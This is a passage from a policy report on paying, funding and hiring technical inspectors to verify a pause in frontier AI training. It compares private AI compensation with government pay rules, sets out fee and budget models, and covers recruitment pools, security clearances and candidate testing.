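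One-off payments also distort the averages. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI paid retention bonuses, some worth millions, after Meta hired more than 20 of its employees in 2025. These bonuses may partly explain why the average wage at OpenAI's British subsidiary, £794,000, was more than twice the highest salary advertised for the training engineer. Another likely reason is that OpenAI's highest pay packages go mainly to top researchers, and London is its largest research center outside the United States.

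### The gap as a ratio

The table compares these figures with the American pay cap and with the top salary at Britain's institute, converted at $1.33 to the pound. The first two rows compare only salaries.

| Private pay | Amount per year | Multiple of US cap | Multiple of top UK salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI network engineer, base pay | $230,000–342,000 | 1.2–1.7 | 1.2–1.8 |
| OpenAI training engineer, base pay | $295,000–445,000 | 1.5–2.3 | 1.5–2.3 |
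| OpenAI UK average, wages only | £794,000 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Anthropic average, including stock and payroll taxes | $1.28 million | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI UK average, including equity | £2.32 million | 15.7 | 16.0 |

The multiples for the two engineers are based on the government's maximum offer, and would be higher for anyone it hired at a lower grade. But the advertised jobs are in San Francisco, where housing is very expensive, so their salaries buy less than the table suggests.

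The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* estimates that people who join AI companies straight from a PhD frequently receive total compensation of twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. An experienced training-infrastructure engineer probably falls in that range. In the example below, which uses a British salary, the ratio is a little under five to one.

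In October, Anthropic was reportedly looking for a personal assistant to its London executives at a salary of up to £145,000, the same as base pay at the AI Security Institute's highest technical level.

### One engineer's decision over four years

Suppose an engineer in London has worked for a developer for a year and is considering a level 7 post at a British inspectorate that pays the same as the AI Security Institute. The private pay figures in this example are assumptions.

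The engineer's salary is £275,000, close to the middle of OpenAI's range for the training engineer. The engineer also received equity worth £1.6 million on joining, to be earned over four years. This £400,000 a year is about a quarter of the average equity award at OpenAI's British subsidiary. A quarter seems reasonable because the median holding at Anthropic is about a quarter of the average there.

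Employees earn equity gradually, a process called vesting, and normally lose any unvested equity when they leave. On a common schedule, a quarter vests after one year and the rest vests monthly over the next three. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes this schedule for the options Anthropic's finance chief received when he was hired. On that schedule, the engineer in the example has already earned £400,000 and would give up £1.2 million by leaving.

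The example also assumes that a new grant keeps equity at £400,000 in the fourth year, that the private employer pays £10,000 a year into a pension, and that there are no bonuses or raises.

| Over the next four years | Stay with the developer | Join the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £1,100,000 | £580,000 |
| Employer pension contributions | £40,000 | £89,000 |
| Equity already granted | £1,200,000 | £0 |
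| New equity | £400,000 | £0 |
| Total | £2,740,000 | £669,000 |

Moving to government would cost the engineer about £2.07 million before tax. The developer pays 1.9 times as much in salary, 4.7 times as much with equity included, and 4.1 times as much with both equity and pensions included. The better public pension makes up only £49,000 of the difference. Tax would take a larger share of the private pay, so the loss in take-home pay would be smaller.

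The £1.2 million of unvested equity the engineer gives up is easy to count twice, because it is the equity part of the next three years' pay. An inspectorate that matched total compensation from the first day would therefore replace it. If the inspectorate matched only the salary and pension, the engineer would still lose £1.6 million.

The result depends heavily on the share price. If the shares halved in value, moving would cost about £1.27 million. If they became worthless, moving would still cost £471,000, or about £118,000 a year, because of the difference in salary. If they tripled, the cost would be about £5.3 million.

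A tripling is plausible. IBTimes UK reports that in April 2026 Anthropic arranged for some current and former employees to sell shares at $25.91. Seven months later, the public paid $83 a share and trading opened at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The $83 price implied a company value of about $1.5 trillion, even with all employee awards counted, which was below the $2 trillion that investors were discussing in early October.

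An engineer at OpenAI is less certain what their shares are worth, because they can't sell them on a public market until the company lists. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. A cautious engineer might value £400,000 of shares at £250,000 or £300,000, which would make a government salary look a little better. But an engineer who expects the company to keep growing may value them at more than the official price, and no realistic government salary would be enough.

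Leaving is especially expensive for employees whose unvested equity has risen sharply in value since it was granted. Anthropic valued the stock units it granted to its chief executive in June 2025 at about $5.39 each. At a price of $83, each unit was worth about fifteen times as much. If the engineer's £1.2 million of unvested shares had risen by the same proportion, they would be worth about £18 million, and the salary offered would have little effect on the decision to leave.

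### When leaving costs less

The same engineer becomes easier to recruit as the original grant runs out. An engineer who leaves a month before the first anniversary loses all £1.6 million, compared with £400,000 after three years. OpenAI has dropped its rule that new employees work six months before any equity vests, so its recent hires have slightly less reason to wait before leaving. An inspectorate could plan its approaches around vesting dates, although the employer could respond with a new grant.

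Engineers whose shares have already vested may be the best prospects. They keep those shares when they leave, and some may have enough money that the difference between £145,000 and £275,000 no longer matters much to them. At the end of June, employees could already exercise options worth $50 billion, about half the $98 billion value of Anthropic's outstanding options. However, engineers who keep their shares would have a conflict of interest if they then inspected the company.

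The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders of Anthropic shares must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, until about the middle of May 2027, though employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. According to IBTimes UK, eligible holders may sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. A government that wanted to hire from Anthropic would therefore probably have more success in the second half of 2027 than now.

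How many of these people would want the job is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists points out that many leading industry researchers have sought university posts at drastically lower salaries to gain more freedom in their research. But inspectors would have little of that freedom, because they would mostly be checking other people's systems and keeping their secrets. The importance of the work would be a stronger attraction. The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff on its current pay, although its work testing models is closer to research than inspecting data centers is.

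### Which posts have a small gap

The gap is smallest for inspectors who count chips, compare logs and maintain meters. A level 4 salary at the British institute is worth about $113,000 to $126,000, more than the median American systems administrator earns. CAISI's two pay bands start at about $120,000. An inspectorate on either pay scale could make a reasonable offer to someone running a university cluster or a government supercomputer. It would have to fund AI-specific training and perhaps pay extra for long stays at remote sites.

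Network specialists are an intermediate case. The bottom of OpenAI's salary range is only about 17% above the American cap, and an interesting job or a shorter working week might make up for that difference. But OpenAI engineers also receive equity, so an inspectorate would do better to look for people with similar skills at companies and laboratories that pay mainly in cash.

The gap is large for the few frontier-scale specialists. Even if their equity were worthless, they could earn nearly twice as much in salary by staying in industry as by moving to government.

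## Ways for government to pay more, and who would fund it

Governments can already pay some staff more than the normal scale allows. The easiest methods add an allowance or bonus to an ordinary salary, while the hardest require a new institution. Politics and legal pay ceilings are bigger obstacles than the money. Forty inspectors at $370,000 each would cost less in a year than Anthropic spends on its staff in a day.

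### Adding to a normal salary

British departments may set pay for staff below the most senior grades, within limits that the Cabinet Office issues each year. The AI Security Institute tops up salaries with an allowance paid as part of normal paychecks, according to its *Careers* page. A recent job notice from the institute, *Misuse Red Team*, says the post is outside the standard pay framework for the government's digital specialists because it needs deep expertise in frontier AI.

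The institute could probably offer more than its current maximum of £145,000. Under HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025), a Treasury minister must approve a new appointment if total pay, including allowances, exceeds £174,000 or if the possible bonus exceeds £25,000. Until July 2025 these thresholds were £150,000 and £17,500 (Markson, 2025, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*). The institute could therefore raise its top salary by £29,000 and offer a £25,000 bonus without asking the minister, for a total of £199,000, or about $265,000. HM Treasury says the thresholds trigger scrutiny and are not a cap, so a department with a good case could pay more. A department could also seek permission to approve a set number of such appointments itself, normally on condition that none of these people earns more than its chief executive.

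Raising the pay of existing staff is harder. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) limits growth in a department's pay costs to 3.5% this year, and new or larger allowances count toward that limit. A department can request an exception if it shows that its recruitment problems are exceptional and finds savings to match, but the deadline for this year was October 31. Allowances under the standard digital and cyber framework don't count toward the limit, so an inspectorate might put its ordinary cluster engineers on that framework and negotiate separately for the few specialists.

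Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood explain in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that an American agency may pay a yearly bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with the approval of the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the federal workforce. However, salary and bonuses together could not exceed $250,600 in 2025. Someone at that year's salary cap of $195,200 could get at most $55,400 in bonuses, and their total pay would still be well below the $295,000 at the bottom of OpenAI's range for a training engineer.

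The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most relevant experience, because it posts resident inspectors to nuclear plants and pays them extra. Federal law (U.S. Code) lets it depart from civil service pay rules where it considers this necessary, within certain limits. In 1981, it put resident inspectors on a special schedule three steps above the normal one because it was having trouble hiring and keeping good ones (NRC 1998). On the NRC's 2025 schedule, three steps at grade 13 were worth about $9,000 a year, before adjustment for local pay levels.

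According to a vacancy notice on USAJOBS, resident inspectors may also receive a retention payment of 15% of salary each year, which the NRC approved in December 2023 and renewed in February 2026. On a salary of $150,000, that adds $22,500. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* page also lists a relocation payment.

Even so, the posts remain hard to fill. In September 2025 the NRC raised the limit on a posting from seven years to ten because of "continued difficulty" in staffing the program (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Pay may not be the main reason, because inspectors must also live near a particular plant. At a briefing that year, the NRC (2025) expected about 10.8% of staff across the agency to leave during the fiscal year, more than in previous years. A hiring freeze also allowed only a few exceptions, so higher pay could not have filled most vacancies.

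A more positive report by an inspector general found the NRC effective at keeping staff with critical skills, partly because of flexible schedules, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. An inspectorate could offer such schedules to people who analyze records at headquarters, but less easily to those who have to be at a data center.

### Posts and agencies outside the normal scale

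Legislators can also exempt a limited number of posts from normal pay rules. One law lets the NRC's chairman employ up to 210 "exceptionally well-qualified" people at a time, and hire another 20 a year for terms of up to four years. The U.S. Code caps their basic pay at level III of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior officials, which is about $210,000 in 2026. A new recruit may also receive a hiring bonus of up to $25,000. The U.S. Code's *Authority for appointment of certain scientific, engineering, and technical personnel* lets the Energy Department set pay, up to the same cap, for as many as 200 staff who work on safety at defense nuclear facilities.

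That ceiling is only about 6% above the normal federal cap, so these powers would do little to attract a frontier-scale specialist. They would be more useful for hiring a good cluster engineer directly, near the top of the pay range. Exchange Monitor reported that the NRC expected its new hiring and pay powers to cost $2.3 million to $5.5 million, which suggests it planned to use them modestly.

Critical-position pay can go higher. The Office of Personnel Management can grant it for jobs that need exceptional expertise, but the law allows no more than 800 such posts across the government. Pay can't exceed the top of the Executive Schedule, about $253,000 in 2026, unless the President approves more in writing. Salvador and colleagues suggest using critical-position pay for AI jobs. They also propose that Congress let each agency hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts", copying a Pentagon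 program that can pay experts outside the usual range. Twenty would probably be enough for all the frontier-scale specialists in a small inspectorate.

NIST, the parent agency of the American center that tests AI models, has a temporary special authority to hire critical technical experts. A Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would extend it through 2035, but the unofficial tracker congress.wiki shows no progress on the bill since. An inspectorate inside NIST could use the authority to hire its first specialists, but would need another arrangement if the authority expired.

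A more ambitious option is to put the whole inspectorate outside the general pay scale, as Congress has done with bank regulators. A 1989 law, passed after hundreds of American savings institutions failed, strengthened the power of several financial regulators to set their own pay. These regulators must also try to keep their pay comparable, so that they don't compete for the same examiners. AI inspection could face a similar problem if a testing institute, a security unit and an inspectorate all tried to hire the same few dozen engineers.

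The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit public companies, is even further from the civil service. Congress created it in 2002 as a private nonprofit corporation, so federal pay scales don't apply to its staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its board and approves its budget. In recent years its chair earned about $670,000, more than the highest salary OpenAI advertises for a training engineer. A similar body could pay specialists competitive salaries and still give inspectors legal powers, but Congress would have to create it.

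### A laboratory run by a contractor

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a different solution, in which the government pays an outside organization to run a National AI Laboratory. The laboratory would be a federally funded research and development center, which works for one agency over a long period but employs its own staff. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA, is an example. Federal pay scales don't cover these employees, but the government limits how much of each employee's pay it will reimburse, to $646,000 for 2024.

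The Commerce Department may not need a new law to set up the laboratory. Under federal purchasing rules, it would have to show that no existing organization meets the need and that it has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. It would then choose an operator and secure steady funding from Congress. Recent centers took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. The department's cybersecurity center, for example, took 17 months from the first notice in April 2013 to the contract award. That could be too slow for a pause that begins at short notice.

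The proposed prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That budget is about $186,000 per employee for all costs, so the average salary must be well below what a leading AI developer pays. A laboratory could pay more only if its sponsor gave it a larger budget per employee.

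The proposed laboratory would study and test models, so its staff would need a different role in inspections. Officials generally have to make the decisions that carry government authority, such as declaring a breach. The laboratory's specialists could accompany a government inspector, read the training code and estimate the computation, while the inspector questioned the company and signed the report. The specialists could spend the rest of the year on research they were free to publish, which might attract people who wouldn't want to inspect full time.

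A weakness of this arrangement is that close oversight can bring complaints of micromanagement and lost flexibility, as happened when the Energy Department tightened oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them. An inspectorate would probably meet the same complaint, because it would need close control over anyone who handles a developer's secrets. A contractor also cannot replace all the government's own specialists, because the sponsoring agency is required to have expertise of its own.

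### Who would pay

Congress funds the American testing center through annual appropriations. The center's funding has stayed at $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs close to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would require. An inspectorate funded this way would have to compete for money every year, including years when nobody had recently caught a developer breaking a promise.

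The inspected companies could pay instead. The NRC charges nuclear operators by the hour for work specific to their plants, including inspections, and recovers much of the remaining cost through annual fees. License fees cover more than 80% of its budget, according to an opinion piece in Fierce Network.

Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend, so these fees do not free it from politics. The Trump administration proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8% and eliminating nearly 200 posts, although most of the savings would go to operators instead of taxpayers. The main bank regulators are better protected because they can spend their income without an annual vote. Fees would give an AI inspectorate little independence from Congress unless it had the same power.

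Fees could instead make the inspectorate depend on the companies, especially if one company paid a large share and could take its business elsewhere. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, relied on fees from the banks it oversaw. A US Senate subcommittee (2011), in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, reported that Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the regulator's revenue. It also found that the regulator's examiners identified serious problems at the bank for years without forcing it to correct them. Washington Mutual failed in 2008. This doesn't prove that the fees caused the weak supervision, because the regulator's leaders also favored light regulation. But there are so few leading AI developers that each would probably pay an even larger share of an inspectorate's costs.

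An inspectorate could reduce this risk by charging a fixed annual fee for each installed chip. The chips stay in the building when a developer pauses training, so the inspectorate would keep its income, which it would lose if it charged for each training run. Hourly fees, by contrast, would give companies a reason to object to every long inspection and inspectors a reason to prolong them. With a fixed fee, a budget of $14.8 million spread over a million H100s, for example, would cost owners about $15 per chip each year. Each chip costs roughly $31,000, so owners would save very little by leaving chips off the register. The law should also prevent companies from choosing their regulator or negotiating the fee.

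### A budget for forty posts

The table below is an illustration that assumes 40 technical posts, because there is no inspectorate whose costs could be used. The lowest pay figure is close to the most a federal employee on the general scale can receive with bonuses. The middle figure is the midpoint of OpenAI's advertised range for a training engineer, and the highest is Anthropic's reported average. The last two columns compare each total with Anthropic's staff costs, about $6.8 billion a year at the third-quarter rate that Hale reports.

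| Cost per post | Total for 40 posts | Share of Anthropic's yearly staff bill | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $10 million | 0.15% | 13 hours |
| $370,000 | $14.8 million | 0.22% | 19 hours |
| $1.28 million | $51 million | 0.75% | 2.7 days |

The first two rows cover pay alone. If payroll taxes, pensions and health insurance added 30%, those totals would rise to $13 million and about $19 million. Anthropic's average already includes such costs. None of the rows includes managers, lawyers, travel, secure offices, power meters or the computing needed to practice on real training runs. Forty people would be too few for some designs, since each post staffed around the clock takes about five people and forty could cover eight posts.

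The highest row leaves out Anthropic's restricted stock units. At very roughly $2 million a year per employee, these would raise the total for 40 posts to about $130 million. Anthropic also expected a single charge of about $8.2 billion for such stock on the day it went public, which is more than the yearly staff bill used in the table, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026).

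An inspectorate has no reason to pay everyone the same, however, because most of its posts need ordinary cluster engineers. If it hired 34 of them at $200,000 and six frontier-scale specialists at $600,000, total pay would be $10.4 million, only slightly more than in the first row. A government could easily afford those six salaries, but few of the pay authorities described above allow an agency to offer $600,000. The specialists would therefore probably need to work for a contractor's laboratory or a body like the PCAOB.

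### Evidence that pay changes who applies

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes the best-known experiment on public pay, which took place in Mexico in 2011. A government program hiring 350 community development agents for poor municipalities randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. It tested applicants' intelligence, personality and motivation, then chose at random which eligible applicants received offers.

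The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on the intelligence test and had earned more in earlier jobs. They were no less interested in public service than those who applied at the lower wage. The higher wage also raised the share of people who accepted an offer by about 15 percentage points. The researchers estimated that each 1% increase in pay increased the number of willing recruits by about 2%. People were much less likely to accept jobs far from home or in municipalities with worse conditions, but the higher wage partly made up for these disadvantages.

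These findings probably apply best to cluster engineers, whose other job offers are similar to government pay. The result for unattractive locations is encouraging for an inspectorate that must cover remote data centers. But the experiment tested a raise of one third for people with modest alternatives. A frontier-scale specialist could still earn several times as much in industry even if government pay rose by a third. The experiment also measured who applied and accepted, so it cannot show whether better-paid inspectors would find more violations.

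Higher pay can also discourage some well-suited applicants. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied the expected earnings stated in advertisements for a new community health promoter job in Uganda. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but put off some of the most socially motivated, who tended to stay longer and perform better. Because the job was new, people seem to have treated the pay as a clue to its purpose. An inspectorate would also be new, so it should probably advertise the purpose of the work as prominently as the salary.

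### Resentment, politics and bidding

Other officials may resent specialists who earn much more than they do. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), Card, Mas, Moretti and colleagues told randomly chosen University of California employees about a website listing their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and jobs and more likely to plan to look for another job. Those above the median became no more satisfied. If an inspectorate paid each of its six specialists three times as much as each of its 34 engineers, some of the engineers might therefore leave.

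Clear rules might reduce the resentment. The British digital framework bases its allowances on skills, which departments assess every year. An inspectorate could do the same, so that any cluster engineer who learned to estimate utilization or review training code would qualify for the higher rate. This would also give engineers a reason to stay. Employing the specialists through the contractor's laboratory would avoid some direct comparisons of pay, although they would still work beside the inspectors.

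Politicians may object too. A specialist on $370,000 would earn almost 50% more than a member of the US cabinet. The PCAOB's independence from federal pay scales did not protect its high salaries. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board, and the SEC later cut the chair's pay by about half when it approved the board's 2026 budget. An inspectorate would be safer if it paid very high salaries to only a few people and its legislation explained what those salaries were for.

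A more basic objection is that industry can always outbid the government. According to openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that companies' much higher salaries had created a huge imbalance in talent that would take a long time to correct. Anthropic's quarterly staff costs were about 3.5 times as large as a year earlier, partly because it had hired so many people. A developer that wanted to keep a particular engineer could match any offer a government would realistically make.

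But an inspectorate needs only a few specialists, so it can look for people who are already considering leaving and pay them enough that they can afford to. Britain's institute has recruited this way. One of its team leaders, Xander Davies, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. An inspectorate would also need fewer specialists if it had better access to information. Krueger's first recommendation was to regulate the companies more seriously, and he wanted independent experts to see how the companies develop their models. If developers had to keep complete records in a standard form, cluster engineers could do more of the checking.

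The inspectorate would still have to keep its offers from falling too far behind developers' pay. The NRC's supplement for resident inspectors was three pay steps in 1981 and still three in 1998. In AI, a fixed supplement could become inadequate within a year or two. An inspectorate could instead set specialists' pay each year as a fraction of the base salaries developers advertise. It would ignore equity, which it could never match, and would have to accept that some of the people it wanted would decline its offers.

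## Finding, testing and training candidates

An inspectorate that can pay well still has to find several dozen people, check that they can do the work, and train them before a pause begins. The main difficulty is time. Anthropic promised a delay of at least six weeks, and even the fast routes into US government jobs usually take three to six months. If a government started recruiting inspectors on the day of such a promise, they would probably arrive after the pause had ended.

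### Dividing the work into posts

The tasks and skills described earlier suggest three kinds of job. Frontier-scale specialists would estimate the size of training runs, review their code and question researchers. Site inspectors would count chips, trace cables, install meters and compare records. Analysts at headquarters would check the registers, monitor readings from the inspectorate's own meters and decide which sites to visit next.

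The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, gives its inspectors both field and headquarters duties. According to an IAEA vacancy notice, inspectors in the field audit a facility's records, take samples and service surveillance equipment. At headquarters, the same inspectors prepare visits, review data from cameras and seals, and compare it with what the country has declared. Other staff develop the equipment and run the laboratories.

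This arrangement would suit data centers too, because someone who has walked through a building will understand its meter readings better. It would also give site inspectors some months at home each year. Because the draft treaty keeps data on site, analysts could do less from headquarters and more of the staff would have to travel.

The table divides the forty posts in the earlier budget. The numbers are an illustration.

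| Post | Number | Most likely recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-scale specialist | 6 | Engineers who have run training at AI developers |
| Site inspector | 22 | Supercomputing staff, data center technicians, cloud engineers |
| Headquarters analyst | 12 | Cloud engineers, recent PhDs, evaluators from nonprofits |

An inspectorate could fill the 34 ordinary posts by training people from related jobs, but not the six specialist posts, which require experience that no course can replace. A good site inspector might become a specialist after some years, but only if a developer or a national laboratory let them work on large runs.

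Even forty people would be a large team by government standards. The Institute for Law & AI, which studied how quickly the US government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, counted slightly over 20 staff at CAISI.

### Where the candidates are

Supercomputing staff at national laboratories and universities are probably the best match for the site inspector posts. Their machines run scientific simulations that, much like AI training, require thousands of chips to work together. They already work with job schedulers, fast networks and checkpoints. They would have to learn how a training run differs from a simulation, but that is much easier than learning about clusters from scratch.

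One person the Institute for Law & AI interviewed thought the national laboratories had more AI expertise than people generally realize and were less short of staff than other parts of government, but said they also had trouble recruiting. An inspectorate that hired many of their engineers would move a shortage from one public body to another.

Cloud reliability engineers keep online services running and spend much of their time working out from logs why something failed. They know what ordinary customer traffic looks like, so they would be suspicious if a service supposedly run for customers behaved differently. Fewer of them have run training on thousands of chips. They also cost more than university staff, because large technology companies pay partly in equity. But the institute found that those companies often employ a higher proportion of US citizens than the leading AI developers do,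 which makes security clearance easier.

Data center technicians know racks, power and cooling, and might notice a row of machines that is missing from the floor plan, but they are in short supply. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* cites a survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry research group, in which more than half of data center operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates. Operators are increasingly confident that they can train junior staff, but they are so short of experienced people that some try to persuade older staff to postpone retirement. An inspectorate would therefore do better to hire juniors and train them to count chips and fit meters. It might also persuade a few retiring managers to teach part-time.

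Recent PhDs would suit analyst posts. They can read training code and follow new methods, and they have no unvested shares to lose. But few have operated a training run close to the size of the leading ones, and the institute warns that academics are less used to urgent operational work. Many are also foreign nationals, which can rule them out of classified jobs.

Evaluators at nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research tend to care about the public interest and expect lower pay. They are also more likely to be US citizens than researchers at large companies, partly because small organizations can rarely sponsor visas. But there are few of them, and they know more about models than about data centers. Some independent researchers have made useful contributions to AI security with only a bachelor's degree, so an inspectorate that required advanced degrees would exclude them.

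For the specialist posts, the most promising candidates are engineers who have already made enough money or have left a developer on principle. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and he was willing to lose most of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticize the company. But he had worked on forecasting and governance, and people who resign over safety may more often be researchers than the engineers who keep clusters running. An inspectorate needs at least a few of those engineers.

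An international inspectorate would also need candidates from countries that have never trained a leading model. The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem since 1983 by running a ten-month traineeship for young graduates and junior professionals, especially those from countries with little or no nuclear industry. Trainees may go on to work for the IAEA or for their own country's regulator. A similar program would take years to produce many inspectors, but it would make the inspectorate less dependent on recruits from the two countries it would watch most closely.

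### Whether a pause would release engineers

A pause would probably not solve the recruiting problem. Engineers who train models would have less to do, but their employers may move them to other work. During its pauses in 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, about 3% of its 5,300 employees, to work on security, reliability and privacy, and they stayed with the company.

They were also poorly suited to the posts that are hardest to fill, because product engineers don't usually run training clusters. A developer has good reason to keep its training engineers during a short pause, because it will need them again within weeks. Anthropic is also using its current delay to set up new computing systems, which is work for training engineers.

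A pause of a year or more might lead some engineers to leave. Some would get bored with maintenance, and their shares might fall in value if investors expected slower growth. But their shares would continue to vest, and customers would still need existing models to run reliably. An inspectorate should therefore not count on being able to hire engineers because of a pause.

### What attracts recruits besides pay

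*Resident Inspector*, an NRC recruiting page, quotes nuclear inspectors who talk mainly about public service and visible results. One has spent 15 years in the job and calls it "a commitment to public service and a better future". Another says nothing is more rewarding than seeing the results of daily walks through the plant. The NRC chose these quotations, so they show what it thinks will appeal to applicants and are probably weak evidence of how its average inspector feels.

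The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides services to other US agencies, gives them similar hiring advice in its *AI Guide for Government*. GSA says agencies cannot match private salaries but can offer interesting, meaningful work and recognition. It also warns, importantly for an inspectorate, that people who work on AI expect to practice it, however much they like an agency's mission.

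Inspectors would spend much of their week comparing registers and checking meters, which could soon bore a capable engineer. The inspectorate could reserve some time for technical work, such as improving detectors or running training jobs on a practice cluster. This would also help staff keep up with the field.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary technical posts in government attract plenty of applicants. The Energy Department received more than 100 applications for one software engineering role and about 175 for a data scientist role, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*. The jobs were part of Tech Force, a program that brings technologists into federal agencies for two years. A post requiring months at a remote data center might not be as popular.

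### From vacancy to first day

An American agency needs an approved job description before it can recruit anyone, and at the Energy Department only a certified specialist may approve one. An official there used the department's AI tools to write a description faster, but still had to wait for the specialist. The department had wanted ten developers but had the budget for only two. An inspectorate could save some weeks by having its descriptions approved before it has vacancies.

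The next step is to avoid a full competition, which can involve scoring and ranking every applicant. CAISI is doing this through direct-hire authority, a US government procedure for shortage occupations. The hiring official receives every application that meets the minimum qualifications, without ranking or veterans' preference. Applicants to CAISI need a year of specialized experience at the right level, and a degree does not count toward it. That rule would help an inspectorate hire good cluster engineers who never finished university.

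An agency with such a power may not use it well. Congress exempted most NRC jobs from competitive hiring rules decades ago, but Robertson (2024), in *New Nuclear Requires New Hiring at the NRC*, found that the agency still follows procedures much like other agencies'. It asked for direct-hire authority in 2006, and the Office of Personnel Management refused because the NRC's posts were already exempt. The NRC then created its own version, with the same restrictions on which occupations it covers. In 2023 auditors found that staff and managers were confused about which laws and policies applied to the agency. An inspectorate would need both hiring powers and recruiters who understand them.

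Britain allows exceptions to its usual hiring rules while keeping some outside control over them. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates government recruitment, normally requires fair and open competition, but it can exempt appointments when the needs of the civil service justify this. The AI Security Institute approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to starting a new job about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

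The commission responded with "Class Approvals", which let the institute recruit a small number of people within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates had to complete several technical and behavioral interviews. The institute reported regularly on how it was using the exceptions, and the commission allowed more of them as its confidence grew. The commission also publishes exceptions for senior posts, and has since offered the arrangement to other organizations. An inspectorate could ask for the same arrangement, but the exceptions are for fixed periods and might not suit permanent staff.

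US federal hiring remains slow even with exemptions. The Institute for Law & AI examined the three federal routes that seemed most suitable for bringing in experts at short notice and found that each typically takes three to six months. There can also be a long delay between accepting an offer and starting work. About five months after the government announced Tech Force, the program had made around 200 hires but only about 10 had started, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*.

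### Clearances and citizenship

Some of this delay comes from security clearance, the government's check on whether a person can be trusted with secrets. In the United States, a Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more, because investigators have to interview the candidate's family, friends, neighbors and former employers.

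Candidates can quickly accumulate in the queue for security clearance, as they did at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American networks. In June 2026 its acting director planned to hire 329 people and expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of the month, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*. In September, the agency's chief said roughly 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A good engineer with another offer may take it rather than wait for clearance.

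An interim clearance can save several months by letting someone start after an initial review. Agencies differ in how much they allow people with interim clearances to do, and some restrict them so heavily that there is little point in starting early. Transferring a clearance from one agency to another can also take weeks or months. Past drug use is another obstacle, particularly for candidates from Silicon Valley. Some agencies show almost no tolerance for it, although others overlook use from several years ago.

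Citizenship requirements exclude more people. Only US citizens can hold American clearances, though the government can sometimes give others limited access. Most people with AI PhDs in the United States were born abroad, and although some have since become citizens, the rule still removes a large part of the pool. British rules depend more on residence. Candidates for the common "Security Check" clearance usually need to have lived in Britain for about five years, so a foreign engineer who has lived there that long may qualify.

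An inspectorate could avoid much of this by giving a Top Secret clearance only to staff who need one. Inspectors who examine a company's racks and logs would handle trade secrets, which are not normally classified. The analysts who use intelligence to choose sites would need a high clearance, but they could tell inspectors where to go without explaining why. Everyone would still need a background check, because a foreign government or a rival company would pay well for a copy of a leading model. The developers, and perhaps intelligence agencies, might insist on stricter vetting, especially at sites also used for military work.

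Suppose hiring takes three to six months and basic training takes six. A recruit who needed only a background check could begin limited inspections nine to twelve months after applying. Waiting another six to twelve months for a Top Secret clearance before starting would extend that to between fifteen months and two years.

### A test for choosing inspectors

Résumés will not show who can inspect an AI data center, because nobody has done the job before. The Institute for Law & AI found that government hiring managers often lack the knowledge to judge AI specialists, and the GSA recommends leaving that judgment to staff who work in AI. A new inspectorate would have no such staff, so it should hire its AI specialists first and borrow examiners from a national laboratory or the AI Security Institute to select them.

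The most useful test would probably be a small version of the work. In the example proposed below, each candidate has three hours to study a day of records from a 4,000-chip cluster and the operator's list of jobs.

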